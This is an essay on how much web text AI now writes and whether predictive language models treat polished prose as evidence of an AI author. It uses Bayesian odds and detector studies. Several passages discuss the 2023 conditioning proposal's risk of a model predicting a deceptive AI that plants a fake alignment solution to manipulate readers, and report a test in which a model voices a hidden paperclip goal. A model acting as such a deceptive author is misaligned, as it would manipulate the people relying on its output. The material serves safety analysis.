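# The growth of AI-written web text and whether predictive models take polished prose as a sign of an AI author

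## Why it matters whom a predictive model takes the author to be

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that developers collect mostly from the web. People wrote nearly all of that text until late 2022, but AI systems now write or revise a growing share of it. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24 percent of the pages open to automated collection contained AI-written or AI-revised text in August 2026, up from near zero before 2022. A new model therefore learns from both people and older models, and it can learn which kinds of text tend to come from each.

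A model that takes polished prose as a sign of an AI author could cause trouble for anyone who wants it to produce what a careful human would have written. Careful humans spell and punctuate well, and AI systems almost always do too. If most of the clean prose in a model's training data came from AI, the model may continue a clean text as an AI would, even if the user had a human author in mind. How much that matters depends on how prediction works, and on a 2023 proposal for getting safe work out of very capable models.

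### How a model learns to predict text

A developer assembles a training corpus, the text the model will learn from, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model learns p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), the probability of token i given all the tokens before it. To generate text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

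A model with only this training is a base model. Companies usually train it further to act as a helpful assistant, which makes it a post-trained model.

Predicting the next token well takes a good deal of knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a page that asks for 347 × 28 and begins a worked solution. Continuing that page reliably requires knowing how to multiply. Similarly, continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires some model of his opinions, his habits of speech, and what he would be likely to say to that audience.

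The point about Obama also holds for unnamed authors. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) built a toy case, an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has a single author, whose type is not labeled. Andreas generated 10,000 short articles this way and trained a small language model on them. Although the encyclopedia as a whole was incoherent, most of the articles the model generated were coherent: 31 percent fitted an A-type author, 33 percent fitted a B-type, and the remaining 36 percent fitted only an O-type. A simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98 percent accuracy from the model's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas started the model in the average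 state for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89 percent of the time.

So the model had learned to track the author without being told to, because the author's type helped predict the next statement. Real text is far messier, and Andreas says that real models do this less cleanly. In one real case that Andreas reviews, from 2017, researchers trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Forcing that unit up or down made the generated reviews favorable or hostile.

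Current models can pick up much finer detail about authors. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time, with no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer of 55 percent of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, none of which had ever been public. When asked only whether a human or an AI had written a text, Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97 percent of the fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents. Because these were post-trained models answering direct questions, the results show that the models contain information about authorship, but not how much a model uses it when it simply continues a text.

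A short formula shows why it would. Write a for a possible author. Then

p(continuation | context) = Σₐ p(a | context) × p(continuation | a, context)

A predictive model has to estimate how likely each continuation is, given the text so far. That probability is a sum over all possible authors of how likely each author is, given the text so far, times how likely that author would be to continue this way. If the context leaves a 70 percent chance that the author is human and a 30 percent chance that it is an AI, about three in ten continuations should read as the AI's. Once a continuation starts to read like the AI's, its opening sentences become part of the context and make the rest more likely to read that way as well. A good predictor's output matches this sum, whether or not the network computes it internally.

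### Conditioning

Conditioning means giving a predictive model some context, such as a title, author, venue or date, so that it predicts the text that would go with it. The most familiar way to do this is with an ordinary prompt. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model to a device that predicts what a camera will show. The camera stands for the whole process by which writing reaches the web and is then collected and filtered into the training corpus. Prompting the model means supposing that the camera saw the text in the prompt. The model's prediction then reflects the circumstances most likely to have produced that text, including who wrote it and when.

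Small changes of context can greatly change what a model writes. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". (The alignment problem is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.) The model produced an article that began by saying no single solution exists, as most articles with that title would. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the heading, referring to the Alignment Research Center, a research group, the model produced a document framed as a full solution. Neither text contained a solution, but the added words changed the kind of document the model predicted, and with it the kind of author.

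This technique is limited because a user can condition only on observations, meaning things that could appear in the corpus, and not directly on facts about the world. If a user types "written by a human" above a text, the model conditions on those words appearing there. An AI system, or a person passing off AI text as their own, could have added the same words, so the model may still predict an AI author. Dates and web addresses can also be wrong or forged.

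### The 2023 proposal

Hubinger and colleagues proposed a way to get valuable work from a very powerful language model without first solving the problem of reading out the knowledge stored in it. They would treat it as a predictive model, one that estimates what text would appear and has no goals of its own, and have it predict the most useful *human* work they could describe. In their running example, AI alignment research, a user might condition the model on a capable researcher starting a project and then ask for the paper that came out a year later. To predict the paper well, the model has to predict the year of work behind it. They hoped to reach human-level and slightly superhuman results this way, and thought text by humans, even unusual ones, would probably be fairly safe to read.

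They did not express the same confidence about text written by AI systems. A model that predicts an author well reproduces the author's aims as well as their skill. If the most likely author of the requested document is a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with its readers' interests, then an accurate prediction is whatever that AI would have wanted them to read.

One example is a request for a predictive model to produce a complete solution to the alignment problem, dated one year ahead. Human researchers are very unlikely to finish one by then. It is also unlikely that a deceptive AI will have published a fake solution to manipulate its readers. But the request rules out the most likely futures, in which no solution appears at all, so the model has to base its prediction on one of the unlikely ones, and that could be the one with the deceptive AI.

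A predictive model could write as a malign AI would even if its training corpus contains no text by one, as long as it gives some probability to such an AI existing. The model does not have to be superintelligent either. Hubinger and colleagues ask the reader to picture a human researcher doing their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write. Following that person's advice would be unwise, even though they have only human abilities. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that if misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist, the method is safe but so was the world without it, and if they are likely to exist, the method is dangerous. The method therefore helps only if users can keep AI authors out of the predictions.

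A model that takes the author to be an AI need not take it to be a misaligned one. Commercial assistants doing ordinary jobs presumably wrote nearly all the AI text now on the web, and a prediction of more of the same would be bland rather than dangerous. But what a model predicts for an AI author also depends on how AIs are described in its training data, and a lot of that material is fiction about machines turning on people. Marks and colleagues report a test in which Claude Opus 4 had to continue from a planted thought about hiding its secret goal. It gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock motive from stories of AI takeover, which they think its post-training is extremely unlikely to have encouraged. Because the planted thought strongly suggested a villain, the test is little evidence of how often a model would produce one without such a prompt. Tice and colleagues (2026), whom Marks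 and colleagues cite, provide stronger evidence that descriptions of AIs in the training data matter. They found that adding more descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pre-training data made the resulting assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs made it behave better.

The description of language models as predictors of characters fits base models best. Anthropic notes that post-training grew substantially during 2025, and that models with longer and heavier post-training may come to behave less like such predictors.

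### Why the danger grows

Hubinger and colleagues saw a hint of the problem in GPT-3.5. Given the heading "The future of AI", the model wrote a short, bland article about jobs and misuse. When they added "This article was written by" at the end, the model continued with "an AI writer". When they put the same words straight after the heading, before any article, it gave the name Sophia. The article's text may have shifted the prediction toward an AI, or the model may have treated such a line near the end of an article as typical of AI authors. The example illustrates their concern, but it is thin evidence. It is a single sample, on the topic of AI, from a post-trained model that may have been biased toward describing itself, and the outputs had changed when they tried again later.

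They gave two reasons to expect the problem to get worse. First, as AI systems write more of the web, the chance that any given text came from an AI goes up, even before considering the text itself. Second, as AI systems improve, very good work becomes more likely to be theirs, so a request for such work is stronger evidence of an AI author. The second reason is especially inconvenient for the proposal because its users would be asking for very good work.

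Chess illustrates how quality can be evidence of authorship. Suppose a predictor has to say who played an exceptionally strong game. In 1990 the best answer would have been a pair of exceptional human players. According to the Computer History Museum's *Challenging the World Champion*, the computer Deep Thought lost to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1989, and its successor Deep Blue first won a tournament game against him in 1996, in a match that Kasparov still won 4–2. By 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a machine. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human player in history, has said he has no chance against the top programs. Onmanorama (2025) puts his highest rating at 2882 and that of the chess program Stockfish 13 at around 3550. The two scales are only roughly comparable, but if they were fully comparable, a gap of that size would give Carlsen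 about 2 points out of every 100 games.

The same moves could appear in a game from 1990 and a game from 2022, but the set of players who could have made them changed between those years.

### From strong chess to clean prose

The chess example is about ability, and it works because the best programs play at a level no human reaches. Polish, meaning correct spelling, grammar and punctuation and an even finish, is a surface quality of a text, separate from the quality of its ideas. Humans have always been able to produce it with time and a good copy editor, so polish alone cannot identify an AI author the way a 3500-rated game can identify a chess program. It could still count as evidence if AI systems produce it much more often than people do, and the more AI text there is, the more that evidence could tip the prediction.

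The *human boundary* does correspond to the chess case. It is the limit of what a human author could plausibly have written in the stated circumstances, and an AI author becomes the better explanation for text beyond it. The boundary shifts with the circumstances, since a person could plausibly write a faultless 300-page survey in five years but not in one afternoon. Hubinger and colleagues discuss, as one safeguard, requesting only text that a human could plausibly have written.

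Another safeguard is *dated conditioning*, which means giving the model a date, usually one before AI text was common, so that a human author is the more likely explanation. Polished prose in a blog post from 2015 then gives little reason to suspect a chatbot, provided the model treats the date as genuine.

An early date and a more modest request would both be more reliable safeguards if polished prose were only weak evidence of who wrote a text. If it is strong evidence, a model could predict an AI author even when a user asks, in tidy prose, for something well within human ability. It is still an open question how strong this evidence is for current models and the current web, and whether either safeguard is enough to make a model predict a human author again.

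## How a growing AI share could turn polish into evidence

How far polish shifts a predictive model toward an AI author depends on two numbers. The *prior share* is the proportion of texts of a given kind and date that are AI-written. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely an AI author is than a human to produce polished prose. As the prior share rises, the same polished page becomes more likely to be AI-written, even if the likelihood ratio doesn't change.

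### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For the two possible authors, it gives

p(AI | polish) = p(AI) × p(polish | AI) / p(polish)

p(human | polish) = p(human) × p(polish | human) / p(polish)

Dividing the first line by the second removes p(polish), which is awkward to estimate, and leaves

p(AI | polish) / p(human | polish) = [p(AI) / p(human)] × [p(polish | AI) / p(polish | human)]

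The left side is the odds of an AI author once the polish is known. The first bracket is the odds beforehand, which come from the prior share, and the second is the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains the likelihood ratio with a medical test, where it is the rate of true positives divided by the rate of false positives. Here the test is whether a page is free of errors, so an error-free page by a careful human writer is a false positive.

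Experienced readers seem to think this ratio is above 1. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell et al., 2025) reports that readers mentioned grammar and punctuation in 24.8 percent of their explanations of their verdicts. They usually reasoned that AI text is grammatically perfect, while human text often has small mistakes.

Suppose that 90 percent of AI-written pages and 30 percent of human-written ones are flawless, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. If one page in 1,000 is AI-written, the odds of an AI author start at 1 to 999, and a flawless page raises them to 3 to 999, a probability of about 0.3 percent. If a third of pages are AI-written, the odds start at 1 to 2 and rise to 3 to 2, a probability of 60 percent. The table gives the probability for other invented values.

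| Prior share | Likelihood ratio 1.5 | Likelihood ratio 3 | Likelihood ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 10% | 14% | 25% | 53% |
| 33% | 43% | 60% | 83% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 91% |

Polish is equally strong evidence in every row of a column, because it multiplies the odds of an AI author by the same amount. In the top row, the starting odds are too low for this to matter.

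If 10 percent of AI pages and 70 percent of human pages contain a mistake, then a mistake is stronger evidence of a human author than polish is of an AI author. Human pages are seven times as likely as AI pages to contain a mistake. If a third of all pages are AI-written, one typo lowers the probability that a page has an AI author from 33 percent to about 7 percent.

Real language models may follow this arithmetic only roughly. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a Bayesian model can help explain a system even if the system only approximates it.

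### What moves the two numbers

The date and the site both mostly affect the prior share. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026, 11.6 percent of pages on the web's most central domains contained AI-written or AI-edited text, compared with 27.5 percent on the least central ones, such as the sites of small businesses and local clubs. The share was also lower on .gov and .edu addresses than on .com. With the invented ratio of 3, a flawless page would be 28 percent likely to involve AI on one of the most central domains and 53 percent likely on one of the least central. The estimated shares cover everything online that month, including pages from years earlier, so the prior should be higher for a page known to be new.

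Genre and venue also affect the likelihood ratio, because they influence how often human writing is polished. If a newspaper's copy editors make 85 percent of human-written articles flawless, and 90 percent of AI articles are flawless, the ratio is 90/85, or about 1.06, and polish is almost no evidence of an AI author. If perhaps 10 percent of the human comments under those articles are flawless, and 90 percent of the AI comments are, the ratio there is 9.

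A predictor can use these differences only as far as the context reveals them. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a text's collection date is a hidden variable that a language model has to estimate. Without a date or a venue, the model averages over plausible ones, and for a modern-sounding text many of the plausible dates will be recent.

A clean text is stronger evidence of an AI author when it is long, because mistakes accumulate with length. Suppose that a typical human makes one slip every 500 words and an AI one every 10,000, at random. At 100 words, most texts from either are clean, and an AI text is only about 1.2 times as likely to be clean as a human one. At 1,000 words, 14 percent of the human texts are still clean against 90 percent of the AI texts, a ratio of 6.7. At 5,000 words the ratio passes 13,000, which looks like near-proof of an AI author, but that figure assumes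 that every human makes slips at the typical rate.

### Why polish is bounded evidence and ability is not

Some people write as cleanly as an AI, either because they are careful or because they have editors. Let s be the share of human texts that come from such authors. Human texts are then flawless at least s times as often as AI texts, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/s. If s is one in ten, the ratio cannot exceed 10, however long the flawless text is. In the example above, including these authors lowers the ratio to 4.3 at 1,000 words, and from over 13,000 to just under 10 at 5,000 words. With a prior AI share of one third, a flawless book could raise the probability of an AI author to at most 83 percent.

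Ability works differently from polish, as the chess example suggested. When no human could produce a text, there is no careful minority of writers to keep p(text | human) from falling toward zero, so the likelihood ratio can grow without limit. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that asking a model for something beyond any conceivable human society essentially guarantees that it will predict an AI author.

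How much a low prior matters depends on the strength of the evidence. Suppose a convincing early date lowers the odds of an AI author to one in a million. If polish is 10 times more probable from an AI than from a human, it raises those odds to one in 100,000, which hardly matters. A result ten million times more probable from an AI than from a human would instead raise the one-in-a-million odds to 10 to 1 in favor of an AI, despite the date.

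Hubinger and colleagues add that a model may give some probability to a superintelligent AI already existing, and that such an AI could fake whatever observations a user conditions on. No description of future events can therefore bring the probability that this AI is the author below the probability that it exists today. If the model puts its existence today at one in 10,000, and a user conditions on a human achievement less likely than that, the AI becomes the better explanation.

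### A human author with an AI editor

Besides text written by a human or an AI alone, there is text that a human wrote and had an AI edit. This is common, at least at work. According to Harvard's summary of *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues, about two-thirds of work-related writing messages asked ChatGPT to modify existing text rather than write new text.

The odds formula covers this case because it holds for any two hypotheses out of several, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Suppose that, for some kind of page, 60 percent of texts are purely human, 20 percent are human with AI editing and 20 percent are AI-written. Suppose also that 30 percent of the purely human texts are flawless, as are 90 percent of each of the other two kinds. Out of 100 pages, 18 of each kind are then flawless, so a flawless page is equally likely to be any of the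 three. The chance that AI wrote or edited it is two-thirds, but the chance that AI wrote it is one-third. Estimates that count AI-written and AI-edited text together, as Visokay and colleagues' do, therefore overstate the prior probability that an AI wrote the text.

An AI-edited text still mostly reflects its human author's ideas and aims, so a model that predicts this kind of author is not far wrong. How wrong it is depends on the extent of the editing, which *MixDetect* (2026) describes as ranging from minor grammar correction to substantial rewriting.

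If AI editors and AI writers leave text equally clean, polish alone cannot separate them, but other features can. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared about 45,000 human and AI-written texts with 273,420 AI-edited versions of the human ones on 14 features of style. Vocabulary was two standard deviations more varied in AI-written texts than in human texts, and word use was more evenly spread. AI editing barely increased variety, slightly reduced evenness, and mainly lowered the proportion of content words, such as nouns and verbs. Given one text of each kind, a simple classifier using these features could tell AI-edited from AI-written text 98 percent of the time, and AI-edited from unedited human text 80 percent of the time.

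By these measures, AI-edited text stays close to its human source. But *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that the two-way version of its detector for mathematical papers could not separate AI-polished human text from AI-generated text. A three-way version was trained on about 71,000 polished passages. A large language model is trained on far more text, but without labels, and it will learn the distinction only if doing so improves its predictions.

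### Where the argument could fail

The formula is sound, but a model may not use polish in this way. It may instead learn AI style markers, the words and patterns that AI systems overuse, and give little weight to correctness. Shan and colleagues' classifier separated human from AI-written text with 92 percent accuracy, and none of its 14 features measured errors. Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing*, a guide by the site's volunteer editors, lists perfect grammar as an *ineffective* indicator because many editors are skilled or professional writers. It links AI to specific words and warns against suspecting formal prose in general. Markers also go out of date. The guide now lists em dash overuse as a historical sign, for text from 2022 to September 2026.

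If models identify AI text mainly by its usual markers, clean prose without them could even be evidence of a human author. Suppose that 20 percent of AI texts and 95 percent of human texts lack these markers. Their absence then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.2. If polish and markers vary independently for each kind of author, multiplying by the ratio of 3 for polish gives about 0.6, which favors a human because it is below 1. This would benefit people who write their own prompts more than people who have a chatbot tidy them first. To test this, researchers could vary the errors and the markers in one passage separately and see which change affects the model's prediction of the author.

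The link between polish and AI may also vanish in the genres that users care about most. Human-written research papers, for example, have usually been cleaned up by reviewers, co-authors and copy editors. Testing for the link would require error counts for human and AI texts of the same genre, date and length, because an average over the whole web could show a strong link that comes entirely from forum posts and product reviews.

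AI text can contain errors too. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) collects the signs that Wikipedia editors cite when they suspect AI, and thirteen of the labels concern errors, including grammatical errors, broken templates and random characters in the middle of a sentence. Most of these are faults in markup and references, which a chatbot can easily get wrong even when its spelling is perfect. People can also ask for typos or add their own while revising. If 60 percent of AI pages were flawless instead of 90 percent, the invented ratio would fall from 3 to 2. It would be best to count errors in published AI text, since fresh output from a laboratory test may be cleaner.

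Another possibility is that the model represents the author only weakly. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely simulating characters explains what AI assistants do. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a post-trained 70-billion-parameter Llama model almost never claimed human-written text as its own. It even denied writing famous texts that it could predict extremely well, such as the Declaration of Independence, so its claims did not simply track predictability. But, as in the tests by Desai and colleagues, the model was answering a direct question. A better test would give a base model two versions of the same opening, one clean and one full of errors, and check whether the clean one leads to more AI-like continuations.

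These objections all suggest that polish has a weaker effect than the argument implies, but the effect could also be stronger, because a model's likelihood ratio can be wrong. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to its writer, aged 17, 28 or 45. The youngest had written the most formal and hedged answer. DeepSeek V4 attributed that answer to an adult in 90 percent of trials, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 8 percent. The three weakest models did no better than chance overall, yet reported average confidence of 73 to 88 percent. Reminding the models that writers adapt to their audience helped some of the better ones but made no detectable difference to the three weakest.

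Lee chose the answers because they ran against the stereotype, and three are too few to show how often models make this mistake. They do show that some models use formality to infer who the author is, and can be confidently wrong. A model could overrate polish as a sign of AI in the same way, particularly if many people in its training data say that flawless prose looks like ChatGPT. Detecting this would require comparing, for the same kind of text, how much polish shifts the model's odds of an AI author with how much it should shift them, given how often humans and AIs in the training corpus write without mistakes.

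## Measurements of how much web and training text is AI-written

To estimate how much web text is AI-written, researchers sample web pages and run them through an AI-text detector, a program that predicts from a text's wording whether an AI wrote it. Five studies from 2026 did this for the open web, and their results range from 7 to 50 percent, mainly because some count every page online, however old, while others count only new pages, only articles or only whole sites. The share in a training corpus can be well above or below the share online because developers filter web text and add other text, some of it AI-written, before training a model.

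### Correcting a count for the detector's mistakes

A detector flags some human pages by mistake (false positives) and misses some AI pages. If θ is the true AI share, then

share flagged = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × false-positive rate

where sensitivity is the fraction of AI pages that the detector catches. Solving for θ gives

θ = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

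Suppose a detector catches 72 percent of AI pages and wrongly flags 4.5 percent of human ones. If it flags 25 percent of a sample, the true AI share is about 30 percent, because the AI pages it misses outnumber the human pages it wrongly flags. If it flags only 5 percent, the true share is below 1 percent, and about nine in ten flagged pages are human-written.

These rates are close to those that Visokay and colleagues measured on English text for their main detector, an open model from the company Pangram. They measured false positives on 30 crawl snapshots from before 2022, when very little web text came from AI. They had set the detector to flag 1 percent of human text in a standard test, but it flagged 4.5 percent of the old English-only pages and 28.5 percent of the old pages that mixed English with another language. The mistakes clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page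 templates caused them. To check that they were mistakes, the researchers ran Pangram's stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the open model had flagged.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because no large labeled set of real AI-written web pages exists, so Visokay and colleagues used test collections. The open model detected between 66 and 100 percent of the English AI text, depending on the collection. In other languages it detected only 36 percent of the AI text, which came from 2023 models.

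### The share of everything online

In the largest count, Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026 by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the public web. They included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words, which excluded 42 percent of the archive. After correcting for the detector's false positives and false negatives, they estimated that 24 percent of the remaining pages in August 2026 were AI-written. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

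The AI share varies widely by language and domain. It was 32.8 percent for pages only in English and 17.0 percent for pages with no English. It was 29.5 percent on .com addresses, 14.6 percent on .org, 6.1 percent on .edu and 5.8 percent on .gov. The share on the least central domains is now more than twice that on the most central ones. The two least central groups, which include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, accounted for 79 percent of the increase since the end of 2021. A predictive model should therefore start with a probability of AI authorship about five times as high for an ordinary .com page as for a .gov page.

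The team's 95 percent credible interval for the overall figure, the range with a 95 percent probability under their statistical model, is only 22.9 to 24.4 percent, but the real uncertainty is larger. The model also used a second detector, Binoculars, on pages with English text, but Binoculars turned out to be hardly better than chance there, so the estimate rests mostly on one detector. The model also puts the AI share at about 2 percent in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT, and most of that is probably leftover error. This error matters most where shares are low. On .gov addresses, the estimate rose by only 4.0 points after December 2021, so nearly a third of the 5.8 percent predates the common use of chatbots.

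The estimate for other languages is even less reliable. If the detector catches 36 percent of AI pages and makes few false positives, it flags only about 6 of every 17 pages counted in the estimate. The rest are inferred from its poor score on text from 2023. If it catches a larger share of today's AI text, the true share of AI pages is below 17 percent.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found a much lower share in the same archive. Their Pew Research Center study sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. In the July 2026 sample, 10 percent of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Across the 2026 samples, the share was about 9 percent on .com addresses, 5 percent on .org and 1 percent on .edu and .gov. These are the shares the detector flagged, uncorrected for its mistakes.

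Both teams used the same open Pangram model, and their latest snapshots were a month apart, yet Visokay and colleagues' figure for English-only pages is three times Pew's. Detector error explains little of the gap. The model flagged about 1 percent of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT. With that false-positive rate and a sensitivity of 72 percent, the formula raises Pew's 10 percent to about 13 percent. Pew also ran 62,370 of its pages through a commercial Pangram detector and got similar totals, which suggests that the open model did not miss much AI text that a better detector would have caught.

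Page length could explain more. Visokay and colleagues left out short and textless pages, which made up 42 percent of their sample, while Bestvater and colleagues mention no minimum length for Pew's. If such pages make up the same share of Pew's sample and contain no detectable AI text, dropping them would raise 13 percent to about 22 percent. The teams also gave the detector different text. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other boilerplate, while Pew used the whole body text of each page, where boilerplate can dilute an AI-written passage. The teams also set different cut-offs for what counts as AI. I think 10 percent is probably too low for pages with a reasonable amount of English prose, which are the ones most likely to end up in a training corpus.

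### The share of new text

The AI share is higher among new pages than in these totals. In Pew's July 2026 sample, 35 percent of the pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI. Only a minority of pages have a usable date, and those pages are not a random sample.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, also arrived at 35 percent, but for pages that were new in a given month of early 2025. They drew 33 monthly samples from the Internet Archive, covering August 2022 to May 2025, and took the earliest saved copy of each page. For each page, they ran a commercial Pangram detector on the longest paragraph if it had at least 100 words. They chose this detector after comparing four, and it made no mistakes on test passages of more than 50 words, but the tests used only 20 AI and 20 human passages for each range of lengths.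 The team did not correct its results for detector error.

The two 35 percent figures agree less closely than they seem to. Pew's figure covers all pages published since November 2022, including the early months when few people published AI text. If the share kept rising, it must be above 35 percent for pages published in 2026.

The highest estimate comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in May 2026 by the marketing agency Graphite. Graphite took 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl, dated between January 2020 and March 2026, and ran them through three commercial detectors, from Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero. An article counted as AI if the detector classified it as mostly AI-generated, and Graphite averaged the three detectors' results. The share of articles classified as AI reached 36 percent within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48 percent within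 two years, and has stayed close to 50 percent since early 2025.

In Graphite's tests, its detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4 and 1.8 percent of 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT as AI-written. They missed on average between 0.1 and 2 percent of 6,000 articles that Graphite had generated with GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. With error rates that low, the correction formula would barely change the result. But Graphite did not test articles that a person had rewritten from an AI draft. The sample may also lean toward commercial publishing, because it includes only pages with a hidden "article" label, which many sites add to help search engines.

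*DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful check because its main count did not use a Pangram detector. The researchers looked for sites where AI had written most or all of the text. They scored 15 pages from each of 117,069 English-language sites with Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, and classified each site from the spread of its scores. In a test on sites from 2014 and copies whose text had been replaced with AI text, the method wrongly flagged about 0.1 percent of the human sites and missed about 2 percent of the AI ones. AI-written sites made up 2.0 percent of sites first seen in late 2022, 25.0 percent in early 2025 and 20.9 percent in early 2026.

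| Study | Sample | What counts as AI | Correction for detector error | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, 2019–2026 | AI-written or AI-edited text | Yes, for both kinds | 24% of all pages, August 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages, 2021–2026 | Significant AI writing or editing | None | 10% of all pages, July 2026; 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT |
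| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages new to the Internet Archive, 2022–2025 | AI-written or AI-assisted text | None | 35% of new websites, mid-2025 |
| Graphite | 55,400 dated English articles, 2020–2026 | Mostly AI-written articles | None, but low measured error | 50% of new articles, early 2026 |
| He and colleagues | 117,069 English-language sites, 2020–2026 | Sites with mostly AI-written text | None; treated as a lower bound | 7.3% of all sites; 20.9% of sites first seen in early 2026 |

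Graphite found a plateau while Visokay and colleagues found faster growth. A simple model shows how far the two can be reconciled. If old pages disappear at the same rate whoever wrote them, then

yearly growth in overall share = turnover × (AI share of new pages − AI share of all pages)

where turnover is the fraction of the web that new pages replace each year. Suppose turnover is 20 percent and half of new pages are AI-written. When the overall share is 10 percent, it grows by 8 points a year. When it reaches 24 percent, it grows by only 5.2 points a year. A plateau among new pages is therefore compatible with a rising overall share, but the rise should be slowing down, and Visokay and colleagues found that it sped up.

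So either turnover has increased or AI text is still spreading in places Graphite did not count, such as small businesses' home pages and service descriptions. The second explanation fits the growth on less prominent sites. Graphite suggests that publishers stopped increasing their output of AI articles because such articles do badly in search results, which would not affect small businesses' home pages in the same way.

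Older sites also show signs of AI-written text. He and colleagues compared pages from before and after ChatGPT's release on 34,172 sites that had enough of both. The later pages scored as clearly more machine-like on 14 percent of the sites, compared with about 1 percent expected by chance. They also found networks of sites built to publish large numbers of posts. One group of 18 sites, whose ad revenue went to the same account, had published more than 290,000 posts, with each site covering a narrow topic such as eggs.

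### What detector counts leave out

Four of the five studies used at least one Pangram detector, so their agreement that AI text has spread is not fully independent. A blind spot common to Pangram's detectors would affect all four counts. He and colleagues' result supports the general trend, but their own detector misses many sites made with newer AI tools. When they built test sites with nine models released in 2026, it missed every site from five of them, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It also missed all 67 sites they made with an updated commercial site builder. A commercial Pangram detector recognized all 67, but would have cost over 300 times as much to run on the full sample. The apparent drop in AI-written sites after early 2025 may therefore have occurred because the detector missed more of them.

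Most of the counts also include text that AI only edited or partly wrote, so they overstate the prior probability that an AI is the author. The method of He and colleagues better distinguishes AI-written from AI-edited text. It was tested on 328 sites whose human text an AI had only polished, and in each round it mistook at most three of them for AI-written sites. Its figure of 7.3 percent for all sites is therefore closer to a prior for strict AI authorship, although it is a lower bound and counts each site once, however many pages the site has.

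Results for a single page are much less reliable than totals. The two Pangram detectors that Pew compared gave the same verdict on 96 percent of pages, but when few pages contain AI text, two detectors can agree on most pages just by labeling nearly all of them human-written. They scored 0.61 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Visokay and colleagues describe a case from October 2026 in which the organizers of the Caine Prize for African Writing put the winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI, and a detector score cannot establish whether that is true.

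Using two unrelated detectors together reduces false positives. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) reports an early test of 2,909 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024. GPTZero flagged 156 of them and Binoculars flagged 96, with 45 in common. Among articles from before March 2022, GPTZero flagged 39 and Binoculars flagged 31. None of these mistakes overlapped, so a flag from both tools was good evidence of AI text. An estimated 4.36 percent of the new articles contained significant AI-generated content, far below later figures for the web as a whole. Figures for professional publishing are also low. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025 that found signs of AI in about 9 percent.

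All of these counts miss some kinds of writing. Crawlers cannot read pages behind logins or inside apps, and many sites block them. Detectors need a fairly long passage, so researchers leave out short posts, comments and reviews, or score a whole thread as one document. This gap matters because polish should be the strongest evidence of an AI author in casual writing.

A detector also finds only text that reads like AI output, so it will count an AI draft as human if someone has revised it enough that it no longer reads that way. These studies don't show how polished the prose on the flagged pages is, so they can supply the prior share in the odds formula but not the likelihood ratio.

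### From the web to a training corpus

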